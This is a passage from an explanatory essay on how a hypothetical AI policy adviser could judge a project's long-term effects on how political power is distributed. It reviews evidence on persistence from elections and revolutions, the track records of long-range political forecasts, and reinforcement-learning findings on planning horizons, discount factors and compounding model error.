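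Other advantages, such as relatives in state politics, could still have helped the winners. Dal Bó and colleagues compared winners and losers on twelve recorded characteristics and found a significant difference in only one. A smaller share of the winners had held public office before entering Congress (79%, against 87% of the losers), whereas one would expect a larger share if better-connected candidates were winning the close races. In the Philippines, where family ties appear to matter more, the same imbalance could produce a larger error.

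### Elites that outlast revolutions

Researchers who study close elections have followed families for a generation or two. Others have followed whole groups for longer, but their studies don't start from a chance event.

China's Communist government took land from landlords and rich peasants around 1950, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 it closed schools and persecuted families from the old elite. In *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), Alberto Alesina and four colleagues used land-reform records, censuses and household surveys to study the descendants. The revolutions made families economically similar for a time, but people whose grandparents belonged to the old elite now earn about 16% more than others and have about 11% more years of schooling. Alesina and colleagues attribute this to knowledge and values that parents passed on, and to networks of relatives that survived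 the persecution.

Such findings, often cited as evidence that the past has lasting effects, can equally be evidence that effects wash out. The revolutions were an enormous attempt to change which families were ahead, and within two generations much of the old ranking had returned. Their effect on the concentration of political power, however, has not faded, as one party has governed China since 1949.

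*People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025) finds a similar contrast after an earlier upheaval in China, the fall of the Ming dynasty in the seventeenth century. Elite families kept their position, while the areas that suffered the most destruction did badly for a long time afterwards. Families more exposed to the destruction passed on a stronger commitment to careers through the civil service examinations. If families recover more easily than places do, an adviser that tracked only a few prominent families could miss a lasting change in the region.

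Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti covered a much longer period by matching surnames in Florence's 1427 tax records with those of the city's taxpayers in 2011. They estimate that the elasticity of today's earnings with respect to 1427 earnings is about 0.04. This implies that a family with twice the average earnings in 1427 would have descendants who earn about 2.8% more than average today.

Even 4% is surprisingly high. About twenty generations separate the two dates, and if each had kept half of its parents' advantage, about a millionth would remain. To leave 4% at a constant rate, each generation would have to keep 85%, which is more than studies of parents and children usually find.

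The economic historian Gregory Clark has proposed an explanation for results of this kind. A family has an underlying social standing that fades slowly, and earnings reflect it only in part, because luck also affects them. Suppose standing accounts for 57% of the differences in earnings, and 88% of it passes to each new generation. The share of an earnings advantage that remains after n generations is then

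0.57 × 0.88ⁿ

which is 0.50 after one generation and 0.04 after twenty. Someone who observed only the first generation, and assumed that half of the advantage would disappear each time, would be roughly right about year thirty but wrong by a factor of about 40,000 after six centuries. How much this matters to the adviser depends on how far beyond year thirty its evaluation horizon extends.

Barone and Mocetti could not trace lines of descent, and people with the same surname may be unrelated. Their data also cannot separate δ from γ. Wealthy Florentines of 1427 may have passed on abilities or habits that had made them wealthy. In that case, the elasticity would show that differences between families last, but not that changing a family's circumstances could create a lasting difference.

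In Georgia's 1832 land lottery, the average effect of winning on a family faded within a generation. The state used the lottery to distribute land it had taken from the Cherokee. Nearly every eligible man took part, and a winner received land worth about as much as the median person's total wealth. Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie followed the families in later censuses. Winners' sons were no richer or more literate than the sons of men who had won nothing, and winners' grandchildren were no more likely to attend school.

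The Chinese and Georgian results may mean that advantages last when they consist of knowledge and contacts, which land alone does not provide. If so, that would favour training councillors over giving councils a single payment. But this is only a conjecture, because the two studies differ in many other respects. A council also loses a trained councillor's knowledge if that person moves to the capital.

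### The dispute over standard errors

Much of the evidence for effects that last centuries comes from comparing places. For example, Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales found that Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages have a more active civic life today than similar cities that did not. This finding would encourage an adviser who is inclined to strengthen local councils.

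Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways. If most of the self-governing cities lay in one part of the country, and civic life is more active there for some unrelated reason, self-government and civic life will be correlated. Standard formulas that treat each city as a separate piece of evidence will then make the result look far more certain than it is.

Suppose a researcher compares 100 towns that form ten clusters, and the towns within each cluster are practically identical. The researcher has only ten independent pieces of evidence, so the correct standard error is √10, or about 3.2, times the one calculated from 100 towns. A result that appears to be 4 standard errors from zero is only 1.3 away. Chance alone would produce a result at least 4 standard errors from zero about once in 16,000 attempts, and one at least 1.3 away about once in five.

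In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economic historian Morgan Kelly examined 27 studies of this kind from leading journals. He replaced the historical variable in each with random numbers, generated so that nearby places had similar values. In most of the studies, these numbers often predicted the modern outcome better than the real historical variable had. Kelly and the econometrician Timothy Conley later developed a remedy that removes broad geographical trends and allows for similarity within large clusters of places. Many of the results they re-examined with it became much less certain.

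Defenders of this research, including the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth, point out that the better studies rely on more than a single correlation across a map. Some compare neighbouring places on either side of an old border. Others check whether the proposed mechanism appears in separate data, since noise that happens to match one map is unlikely to match several independent findings. A result that loses its statistical significance may also still be true, because a wide margin of error is compatible with a large lasting effect as well as with none.

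Among the evidence on lasting power, Kelly's criticism applies most directly to comparisons of regions, such as Shiue and Keller's finding about the areas that suffered most when the Ming fell. Barone and Mocetti worked within one city, so geography cannot have produced their result. In the studies of assassinations and close elections, chance determined which cases had the event, and there is little reason to expect the winners of close races to cluster geographically.

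Those studies are weak in a different way because they depend on few cases. If 17 narrow winners had relatives who entered Congress, five fewer than the actual 22, the gap would have been 2.8 points instead of 4.7. Journals are also more likely to publish studies that find a lasting effect than studies that don't, so the published estimates probably exaggerate how long effects usually last.

### From past averages to a new decision

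Even with these doubts, the evidence counts against the view that every expected difference in power disappears within a few years. An autocrat's death changed the chances of democracy for at least a decade, and a narrow election win probably changed a family's chances of holding power for longer. These effects are modest, but so is the 10-point difference in the council example.

Two reforms in Pakistan resemble the adviser's choice more than any assassination or close race does. Before the 2002 elections, General Musharraf's military government tried to weaken the country's political families by adding seats to the legislature and requiring candidates to have a minimum level of education. Sonnet, Ali Cheema and Farooq Naseer found that one extra seat in a district lowered by 9 percentage points the chance that a member of a political family would win a given constituency. The families won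 as many seats as before but few of the new ones. The education rule disqualified many sitting members, but their relatives stood in their place and often won.

Someone choosing between these reforms could have used such averages, had they existed, without knowing who would win any seat. The averages suggest that creating more positions of power disperses power better than restricting who may hold the existing ones. The reforms are too recent to show whether this is also true after thirty years.

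Effects can also vary widely around their average. Yang (2026), in *A theory of political divergence and gradual institutional change*, argues that some societies gradually absorb a shock, while in others it sets off a chain reaction, depending on their institutions and social structure. If so, an average effect of 10 points might come from an effect of 50 points in a fifth of regions and none in the rest. An adviser that couldn't tell which kind of region it was in should still use the average, but it would gain a great deal from finding out, especially if the project's cost were high.

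For some actions there is no average of past cases to use. Any evidence about effects after thirty years comes from events at least thirty years old, and no region trained its councils that long ago with an AI adviser answering councillors' questions. The adviser could class its project as training for local officials or as officials coming to depend on a new technology. The two groups of past cases might suggest opposite effects, and the records don't show which group the project belongs to. If a government handed most of its routine decisions to AI systems, even a loose comparison would be hard to find, and an estimate of the effect on power would have to come from a model or from someone's judgement.

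## Track records of long-range political forecasts

If no past cases closely resemble a new decision, someone has to judge how it will affect the distribution of power. Psychologists have tested political judgement by collecting people's probability forecasts and scoring them once the outcomes were known. Most of these tests cover months or a few years, and very few come close to the thirty years in the council example.

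### How to score a probability

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance isn't simply wrong if it fails to happen, so researchers average scores over many forecasts. The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

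Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If the adviser thinks a region has a 60% chance of dispersed power, it can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so and a worse score of 0.40 by claiming to be certain.

A low score can also mean that the questions were easy. If one country in ten changes its borders, someone who knows nothing about the individual countries can score 0.10 by answering 0% for all of them. Answering the base rate of 10% for each scores 0.09. A forecaster shows skill only by scoring lower than baselines like these.

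### Experts over one to five years

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began running forecasting tournaments in the mid-1980s. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). The experts predicted, for example, whether multi-ethnic states would hold together and how fast economies would grow, mostly over one to five years.

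*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the findings of the earlier project behind Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to the paper, experts struggled to outperform people from other fields, or to beat base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Their accuracy fell as the events grew more distant, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the subject. The paper rejects the common reading of the book as proof that experts predict politics no better than chance, or than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

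In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock described overconfidence as the book's main finding. Events that experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. Collins explains in his summary of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that assuming the recent past would continue beat the experts' forecasts, and that more elaborate statistical models beat them by a wide margin.

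Chance was also a harder benchmark to beat than it sounds, because each question had a short list of possible answers and a random guesser was right a half or a third of the time. Collins points out that the lists left out absurd answers, such as economic growth of a million per cent. In a post on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that Tetlock had shown experts to be overconfident about controversial questions, not about the core findings of their fields. That defence is little help to the adviser, because how a council project will affect who holds power in thirty years is a controversial question.

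The book contained almost no evidence about longer periods, because few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had reached their target dates. Tetlock once wrote that nobody had shown they could predict geopolitics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

From 2011, a US intelligence research agency ran a larger tournament in which five research programmes competed to produce the best probabilities. Some questions were about who would hold power, such as whether the leaders of Russia and Zimbabwe would change. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86% of daily forecasts. Each year the team put its top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into groups of their own. They stayed ahead the following year, so luck can't explain their results.

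This tournament showed that people can forecast politics well over short periods, and that training and teamwork help. It provides little evidence about forecasting decades ahead, because most of the project's forecasts were for events only one to six months ahead (Muehlhauser 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*).

### Forecasts for 25 years

Tetlock also asked longer-range questions of 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The last of their 25-year forecasts had come due by 2022. The 2024 paper scores the 25-year forecasts on two subjects.

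For the nuclear questions, forecasters estimated how likely a candidate was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, and to back the claim with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. They considered 21 candidates in 1988 and 21 in 1997, most of them countries. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea met both conditions. Pakistan and North Korea were candidates in both years, so they count twice, which makes 5 changes in 42 questions, a 25-year base rate of 12%.

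Only the 1997 group answered the border questions, which were about whether a secession or a dispute with a neighbour would change a country's borders. Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases (23%), including the secession of South Sudan and the conflict between Russia and Ukraine.

The researchers compared specialists with other well-educated forecasters and with two simple rules. One rule always predicted no change, and the other always gave the base rate for the period. The second rule had an unfair advantage, because nobody in 1997 could have known that 23% of the borders would change.

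| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status: no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
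| Borders: no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Over all three periods, the nuclear specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. Specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the nuclear changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the others. When specialists put the chance of a change above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

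On borders, specialists did no better than the others. Their error averaged 0.097, compared with 0.092 for the others, a gap well within the range of chance. Error also grew faster on borders, by about 0.005 a year compared with 0.002 on nuclear questions. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear specialists could rely on firmer knowledge, since building a bomb, unlike breaking up a country, follows well-understood engineering principles.

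Forecasters still beat the base rate after 25 years, so neither group of questions had reached its predictability horizon. But on borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at ten years and only about an eighth lower at 25. The researchers fitted a curve to the results and projected that border forecasts would become no better than answering 50% every time just after 50 years. If borders kept changing at the same rate, 40% would change within 50 years and the base rate would score 0.24, so forecasts would lose their advantage over the base rate at about the same time. The curve was fitted to only three dates, so it is weak support for these projections.

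### How far the result reaches

Tetlock and colleagues wanted questions that were neither hopeless nor trivial, so they looked for variables that change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. They considered it far-fetched that anyone could name the president of the United States 25 years ahead, and did not ask forecasters to try. This choice is consistent with the view that who holds power is harder to predict than slower-changing features of politics, but that view is an assumption of the study, not a finding.

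The concentration of power might change too quickly to qualify. In the two-state model of the region, dispersed power has a 2% chance of ending each year, and so a 40% chance of ending at least once in 25 years. A region with those invented rates would change more often than anything in the study. Real rates could be much lower, but neither nuclear status nor borders measures how equally people within a country share power.

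The evidence is also thin. There were 4 nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and they qualified as specialists based on their own descriptions of their careers or publications. All their correct warnings concerned three countries, two of which, India and Pakistan, tested weapons within weeks of each other. The researchers admit to "loading the methodological dice" by asking easy questions in a calm period. But they also found that the specialists kept their advantage when only the three countries that changed counted as hard cases, so it didn't come just from dismissing obviously unlikely countries.

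Forecasters answered on an eleven-point scale from 0 to 100% and had to round anything below 5% down to 0. As a result, 65% of answers were 0. This scale can't record the small risks that matter most for lock-in. If a region has a 0.5% chance each year of becoming permanently fixed in its present state, the chance over five years is about 2.5%, and a careful forecaster would have had to answer 0.

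The same forecaster should give 12% for 25 years, because small risks accumulate. If f is the chance in one period and the periods are independent, the chance over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

so a 10% risk over five years becomes 41% over 25. Most of the people who gave at least 10% for the first five years then raised their figures too little. Nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. An adviser can avoid this error by doing the multiplication, provided that the risk stays constant.

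The average of several people's forecasts also beat the base rate and most of the individuals who contributed to it, and the benefit was largest at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues think that people disagreed at that range mostly because of random error, which averaging removes. Averaging wouldn't remove a mistake that everyone made.

### One run of history

A forecaster's reputation can depend on whether a single event happens. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25. The other forecasters said 13% and 18%. No such war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out in the first decade, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 over the two forecasts compared with 0.73 for the others.

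Tetlock and colleagues stress that nobody can recover the true risk of nuclear war from one history. If it had been 5% every year, the world would still have had a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without one. The specialists' advantage survived when the researchers assumed milder changes to history, such as Iran having acquired the bomb. It shrank but persisted when they assumed that nuclear weapons had spread to Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya.

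For catastrophes they recommend the logarithmic score instead, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If one forecaster gave a 1% chance that the region's power would become permanently concentrated, another gave 0.1%, and it happened, their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 6.9. An objective like Heitzig and Potham's can depend heavily on the probability of a severe loss of power, so an adviser's score should reflect the difference between 1% and 0.1%. But it takes a great many forecasts to tell those two probabilities apart, and a permanent change of this kind can happen at most once in each region.

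### Why older forecasts teach little

Governments, companies and research institutes made many long-range forecasts in the twentieth century, which could be scored without waiting decades for new forecasts to resolve. Muehlhauser tried this for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He collected past forecasting exercises, looked for studies of their accuracy and commissioned a new study, but concluded that he had learned very little from them.

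Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The early internet might count, depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources available to check it against disagreed substantially.

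Few of the earlier forecasters said how confident they were, so their hit rates are hard to interpret. Being right half the time shows overconfidence in someone who claimed 90% confidence, but not in someone who claimed 50%. Their forecasts usually can't be compared with a simple forecast from the same date either, so nobody can tell whether the questions were hard. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful when nobody planned to check their answers, and apparently nobody checked the best-known exercises.

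Even where one method clearly did better than another in these exercises, researchers can rarely tell why, because nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random. Muehlhauser also doubted that the results would apply to his employer's forecasts, which covered different subjects and came from people with different training. The adviser would face the same doubt, since most of the forecasts he quotes are about technology or population, not political power.

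Modern forecasting websites avoid some of these problems, but they have not existed for long. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav analysed about 45,000 forecasts from each of two sites, PredictionBook and Metaculus, over periods of up to ten years. Forecasts on a given question generally became more accurate as its resolution approached, but forecasts on questions that took longer to resolve were not clearly less accurate than those on quicker ones. The most likely explanation is that people ask different questions about the distant future, often about things that probably won't change much.

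This makes it very hard to estimate a predictability horizon from the data. For PredictionBook, one type of curve suggested that forecasts become no better than guessing after 18 years, and another suggested 75 days. Averaging the horizons of individual questions gave about 10²¹ years with the first type of curve, far longer than the age of the universe. These records also can't provide the doubling time used in the horizon formula.

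### Knowing which events will matter

Forecasters have to notice that an event deserves attention before they can forecast its consequences. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that even an observer who knew everything about the present could not tell which events would prove historic, because that depends on what happens later.

In 2019, a group of computer scientists and a historian compared how important US State Department cables had seemed at the time with whether government historians later included them in the official published record of American foreign policy. They used nearly two million cables from 1973 to 1979 and scored the apparent importance of each from its handling instructions, such as its secrecy and whether it was meant for senior officials. The historians had included 1,723 of the cables, fewer than one in a thousand.

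The officials' sense of importance was informative, since a cable that the historians had chosen usually had a higher score than one they hadn't. But unimportant cables vastly outnumbered important ones, and in the full collection even the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to appear in the record than the lowest-scoring. In a test on cables from 1979, selecting by score yielded 770 cables, including 17 that the historians had chosen. A machine-learning model that also used the text selected 200, including 27 of the historians' choices.

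The adviser would face this problem when deciding which of a government's thousands of routine decisions need a thirty-year analysis. A model trained on past cases might help choose them, but it would miss many and flag far more that turn out not to matter. The cables are an imperfect guide to this, because historians select documents that explain foreign policy, not necessarily those that record a lasting change in who holds power.

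Historians might be able to test their judgement without waiting decades. *Predicting the Past* (2026) proposes that they predict what missing or classified records will show, then check their predictions against documents that turn up later. Someone who studies local government could predict what a closed archive will reveal about a 1990 reform, and learn within a few years whether the prediction was right. This would test their understanding of how such reforms work, but not their ability to forecast future events.

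### Later tournaments and AI forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, with questions running as far as 2100. In 2025 the institute checked the questions that had come due and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI. For example, each had given less than a 10% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year.

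People's accuracy on these early questions showed no clear relationship with their estimates of the risk of human extinction, so a good record over three years didn't show whose forecast for 2100 to believe. In the 25-year study, by contrast, the nuclear specialists were more accurate early on and remained so, but that study's early and late questions were about the same countries and weapons.

An AI adviser would presumably make its own forecasts, so the records of AI forecasters matter too. The institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares language models with people on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In late 2025 the best models were more accurate than members of the public and less accurate than superforecasters, though the gap with superforecasters was narrowing. The ranking may have changed since then, but the test began only in 2024, so its results cannot cover a period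 much longer than two years or show how accurate a model is over thirty.

Researchers could test a language model's long-range forecasts on past events, but models trained on today's internet have the outcomes in their training data. Some groups have therefore trained models only on old texts. One group at the University of Zurich has built a family of small models whose training texts stop at dates such as 1913 and 1929. A researcher could ask the 1913 model how likely each European monarchy was to survive until 1938 and score the answers immediately. Nobody seems to have published a scored test of long-range political forecasts from such a model.

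These tests would also have weaknesses. A later editor's introduction or a misdated scan could reveal the future to the model. Small models trained on limited text may reason much worse than the adviser. Most seriously, the First World War affected the answers to nearly all questions about 1938, so ten thousand of them would amount to far fewer independent tests. Using models whose training text ends at many different dates would help, because their forecasts would cover periods with different wars and revolutions.

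### Forecasting an event and forecasting a difference

All of these records score forecasts of what will happen. The adviser needs to know how much its choice changes the probability of an outcome, and someone can forecast outcomes well while knowing almost nothing about such effects.

Suppose half of a large group of regions train their councils and half build a central office, and the true chances of dispersed power in year thirty are 60% and 50% respectively. A forecaster who knows both figures has an expected Brier score of 0.245. One who ignores the projects and says 55% everywhere has an expected score of 0.2475. A third, who swaps the two figures and would therefore recommend the wrong project every time, has an expected score of 0.255. The best and worst of these forecasters differ by 0.01, less than half the gap between specialists and others on nuclear weapons. Separating them by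 two standard errors would take about 400 regions.

A forecaster can also score well while being wrong about causes. If power was already more dispersed in the regions that chose training, and the training had no effect, a forecaster who said 60% for those regions and 50% for the rest would still score 0.245. Anyone who relied on these accurate forecasts to choose a project could wrongly conclude that the training disperses power.

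Conditional questions don't solve the problem. Forecasters can estimate how likely power is to be dispersed if the region trains its councils and how likely it is if the region builds the office, but only the estimate for the option the region chooses can ever be scored.

It would help to ask forecasters to estimate average effects in cases where chance decided who acted, such as close votes and failed assassinations. A forecaster who had never seen Jones and Olken's results could have estimated how much an autocrat's death raises the chance of democracy, then compared the estimate with their 13 percentage points. Economists have already asked academics to predict experimental results before seeing them, such as how different rewards affect people's effort in an online task, but those effects appear within minutes. A similar test for political power would need many old reforms with outcomes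 thirty years later, because each reform provides only one estimated effect to compare with the forecast, and that estimate may be wrong by several points.

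## Planning with an imperfect model: what a shorter horizon gains and loses

When no comparable cases exist, the adviser has to predict a project's effects from its world model, and small errors in each simulated year could grow into a large one by year thirty. To limit this error, the adviser could end the simulation earlier or give later years less weight. Studies of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that bring it rewards, have found that doing so sometimes leads to better decisions. But a shorter horizon can also hide slow or lasting changes in people's power.

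### How yearly errors add up

A model simulates thirty years by predicting the next year from the present one, then using that prediction to predict the year after, and so on. Each step adds a new error and passes on the old ones, which may grow or shrink.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on the total error. They compare the model's probability distribution with the true one by asking how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. Let Δ be the largest error the model makes in a single step, and K the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two starting points. After n steps, the error is at most

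Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

Suppose Δ is 0.01. If differences grow by a factor of 1.1 at each step, the limit after 30 steps is about 1.6. If they neither grow nor shrink, it is 0.3. If they shrink to 0.9 of their size at each step, it is about 0.1 and stays there however long the simulation runs. As in the weather models, the growth factor matters much more over long periods than the size of each error.

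The model and the real world each have a growth factor, and the theorem uses the smaller one. But a modeller can't make forecasts accurate just by building a model in which differences always shrink. If differences grow in reality, such a model makes larger errors in each step, which raises Δ. The limit describes the worst case, in which all the errors point the same way. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

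In experiments on balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a pendulum, Asadi and colleagues restricted K by capping the weights of a neural network model. An intermediate cap gave the best results. They also tested models of a grid in which two ghosts moved at random. A model that predicted only each ghost's average next position was useless for avoiding them, because on average the ghosts did not move. A model that predicted only the average concentration of power in the region could fail similarly. If power were equally likely to become very dispersed or very concentrated, the model would predict a moderate concentration that may never occur.

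In the two-state model of the region, differences in probability are multiplied by 0.95 each year. Suppose the adviser's model adds one percentage point too much to the chance of dispersed power every year. By year thirty, the error has reached 15.7 points, much more than the 2.1-point difference remaining between the two projects. However, an error that is the same for both projects cancels out when the adviser compares them.

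An error that affects only one project doesn't cancel out when the projects are compared. If trained councils tend to become local elites, which lowers the chance of dispersed power by one point a year, and the model ignores this, then training is 13.6 points worse in year thirty, not 2.1 points better as the model predicts. The adviser therefore needs to be most accurate about how the projects differ, even if it forecasts the region's general condition poorly.

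### Why a shorter horizon can produce better plans

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) uses separate discount factors for the evaluation horizon and the planning horizon, which is how far ahead a planner looks when choosing actions. A common rule converts a discount factor γ into a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps and 0.9 to 10. An adviser could care about the whole next century and still plan with a factor of 0.9 if the resulting plans turned out better over that century.

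A shorter planning horizon can produce a better plan when the model is estimated from limited data, whereas with an accurate model it can only save computing time. The planner picks whichever plan looks best in the model. The more plans it has to choose from, the more likely it is that one of them looks best only because of an error in the model, and a shorter horizon leaves fewer plans to choose from. A very flexible statistical formula can fit the noise in a small sample for the same reason.

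Jiang and colleagues proved that lowering the discount factor γ reduces the number of plans that could be best under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so there is only one such plan unless two actions tie. As γ rises, more plans qualify, and those that already qualified still do. In a problem with ten states and two actions, the number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible plans.

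They also proved a limit on the planning loss, which is how much worse the chosen plan does than the best one when the evaluation discount factor γₑ is used to judge both:

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √( ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n )

R is the largest possible reward in one step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of plans under consideration, n is the number of observations of each action in each state, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The term before the plus sign is the loss from neglecting later rewards, which disappears as γ approaches γₑ. The term after it is the loss from the model's errors, which grows with γ and shrinks as n increases.

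For example, suppose a problem has ten states, two actions, R = 1, γₑ = 0.99, δ = 5% and 100,000 observations of each action in each state, and all 1,024 plans are candidates. The limit on the loss is 92 at γ = 0.9, 85 at γ = 0.97 and 165 at γ = 0.99. This shows why an intermediate discount factor can be best, but the largest possible loss is 100, so the formula is much too loose for choosing one.

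Jiang and colleagues got a clearer result from experiments on 1,000 random problems, each with ten states and two actions. They built models of each problem from 5 to 50 short records of random behaviour, planned with a range of discount factors, and tested the plans in the true problem with γₑ at 0.99. Very small and very large discount factors both produced poor plans. The best factor rose with the amount of data, but it averaged no more than about 0.65 even for the largest data sets, which corresponds to looking about three steps ahead instead of 100.

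They found the same pattern when the planner had an accurate simulator but too little time to explore it. In a benchmark problem about a rover that collects rock samples, looking a moderate number of steps ahead worked best, and the best number of steps increased as the planner ran more simulations.

These results don't show that the adviser should plan only three years ahead. In the random problems, each action could lead to any of five of the ten states, so the effects of a single choice soon faded and a short-sighted planner missed little. The effects may not fade if a choice leads into a region where power can become permanently concentrated. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, studied planners with accurate models and identified features of the rewards and transitions that limit how much a planner loses by using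 a short horizon. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) adds a measure of how much a short horizon changes what the planner's actions lead to. The measure is zero once the discount factor is so high that raising it further would not change the best plan.

A researcher can choose the planning horizon by cross-validation, which means building a model from part of the data, planning with several discount factors, and testing each plan in a model built from the rest. In the random problems, this did nearly as well as the best fixed factor for every amount of data. The adviser could try it with records of how regions changed from one year to the next. But both parts of the data would come from the same past, so the test couldn't reveal that a new technology had changed how regions develop. Heitzig and Potham mention that a model that guides decisions will sometimes have to predict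 events that its own predictions influence, and more data may not remove the resulting error either.

### What a lower discount factor assumes

Later studies mostly support this finding. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeated the experiment with random problems and again found that intermediate discount factors did best, and that the best value rose as the model improved. *POMRL* (2022) found that good prior knowledge also lengthens the best planning horizon, so evidence from other regions might let the adviser plan further ahead. The benefits are less consistent in larger problems. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that lowering the discount factor worked about as well as a standard statistical penalty when the program kept a separate value for every state, but the two methods sometimes performed differently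 when it had to approximate those values.

*The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) showed that lowering a planner's discount factor gives the same best plan as keeping the original factor and mixing the planner's model with another in which every action, in every state, has the same consequences. For instance, planning with a factor of 0.95 gives the same best plan as planning with 0.99 and assuming a 4% probability each year that chance alone decides the region's next state. The planner therefore acts as if the effects of its actions fade faster than its data suggest.

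That correction might be reasonable if the model exaggerated how long effects last, but it is the same size for every action, however much evidence there is about it. In *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (2024), Rathnam and colleagues express this as a prior belief that counts more heavily where there are more data. In the example above, the 4% has the same effect as adding 42 imaginary cases to the record of an action observed 1,000 times, but less than half a case to the record of one observed 10 times. A sensible correction would do the opposite and rely most on the prior belief when evidence is scarce. An adviser comparing a well-documented training programme with a new kind of analysis office would therefore get little protection from errors about the office.

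A planner can instead vary its horizon with the model's reliability. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a program that learns how quickly its model's errors accumulate around each state and plans further ahead where they accumulate slowly. It learned more efficiently than the methods it was compared with. A regional adviser could similarly simulate population decades ahead but party alliances only a few years ahead.

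In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found that longer simulations can work better than short ones. They trained systems on fixed data sets, with no chance to collect more data. They kept several models that all fitted the data but made different predictions about situations it didn't cover, and trained each system to do well on average across those models. Each simulation ran until uncertainty about the next step grew too high, often for 64 to 512 steps, and versions with short simulations failed. The method was competitive with the leading cautious methods on 33 data sets and set a new record on 7.

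They failed because a planner that stops simulating after H steps still needs an estimate of everything that follows. The total value is

simulated rewards over H steps + γᴴ × estimated value of the rest

and that estimate was often far too optimistic. A longer simulation gives it less weight. The adviser faces the same choice. If it stops at year ten, it can either treat everything afterwards as worth nothing or rely on a rough estimate of how valuable the region's position is by then, and the rough estimate may be worse than twenty more years of imperfect simulation. However, Ni and colleagues tested their method on standard benchmark tasks, where a data set can contain a great many steps. Nobody has comparable data on how regions are governed.

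### How a shared future blurs the robot's choice

Heitzig and Potham's objective gives another reason to consider a shorter horizon, one that would apply even with a perfect world model. With ρ = 1, the robot compares the logarithms of two expected sums of yearly terms, and the action with the smaller sum is better.

Suppose two actions have near-term terms of 1 and 2, and the same far-future term F is added to both. F can't change which action is better. But the robot's preference depends on the difference between the logarithms, which is

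log₂ ( (2 + F) / (1 + F) )

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula and do not come from Heitzig and Potham. The strength of the robot's preference, βᵣ, is again 5.

| Shared far-future term F | Gap between the actions (bits) | Preference ratio | Chance of choosing the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.5 to 1 | 61% |
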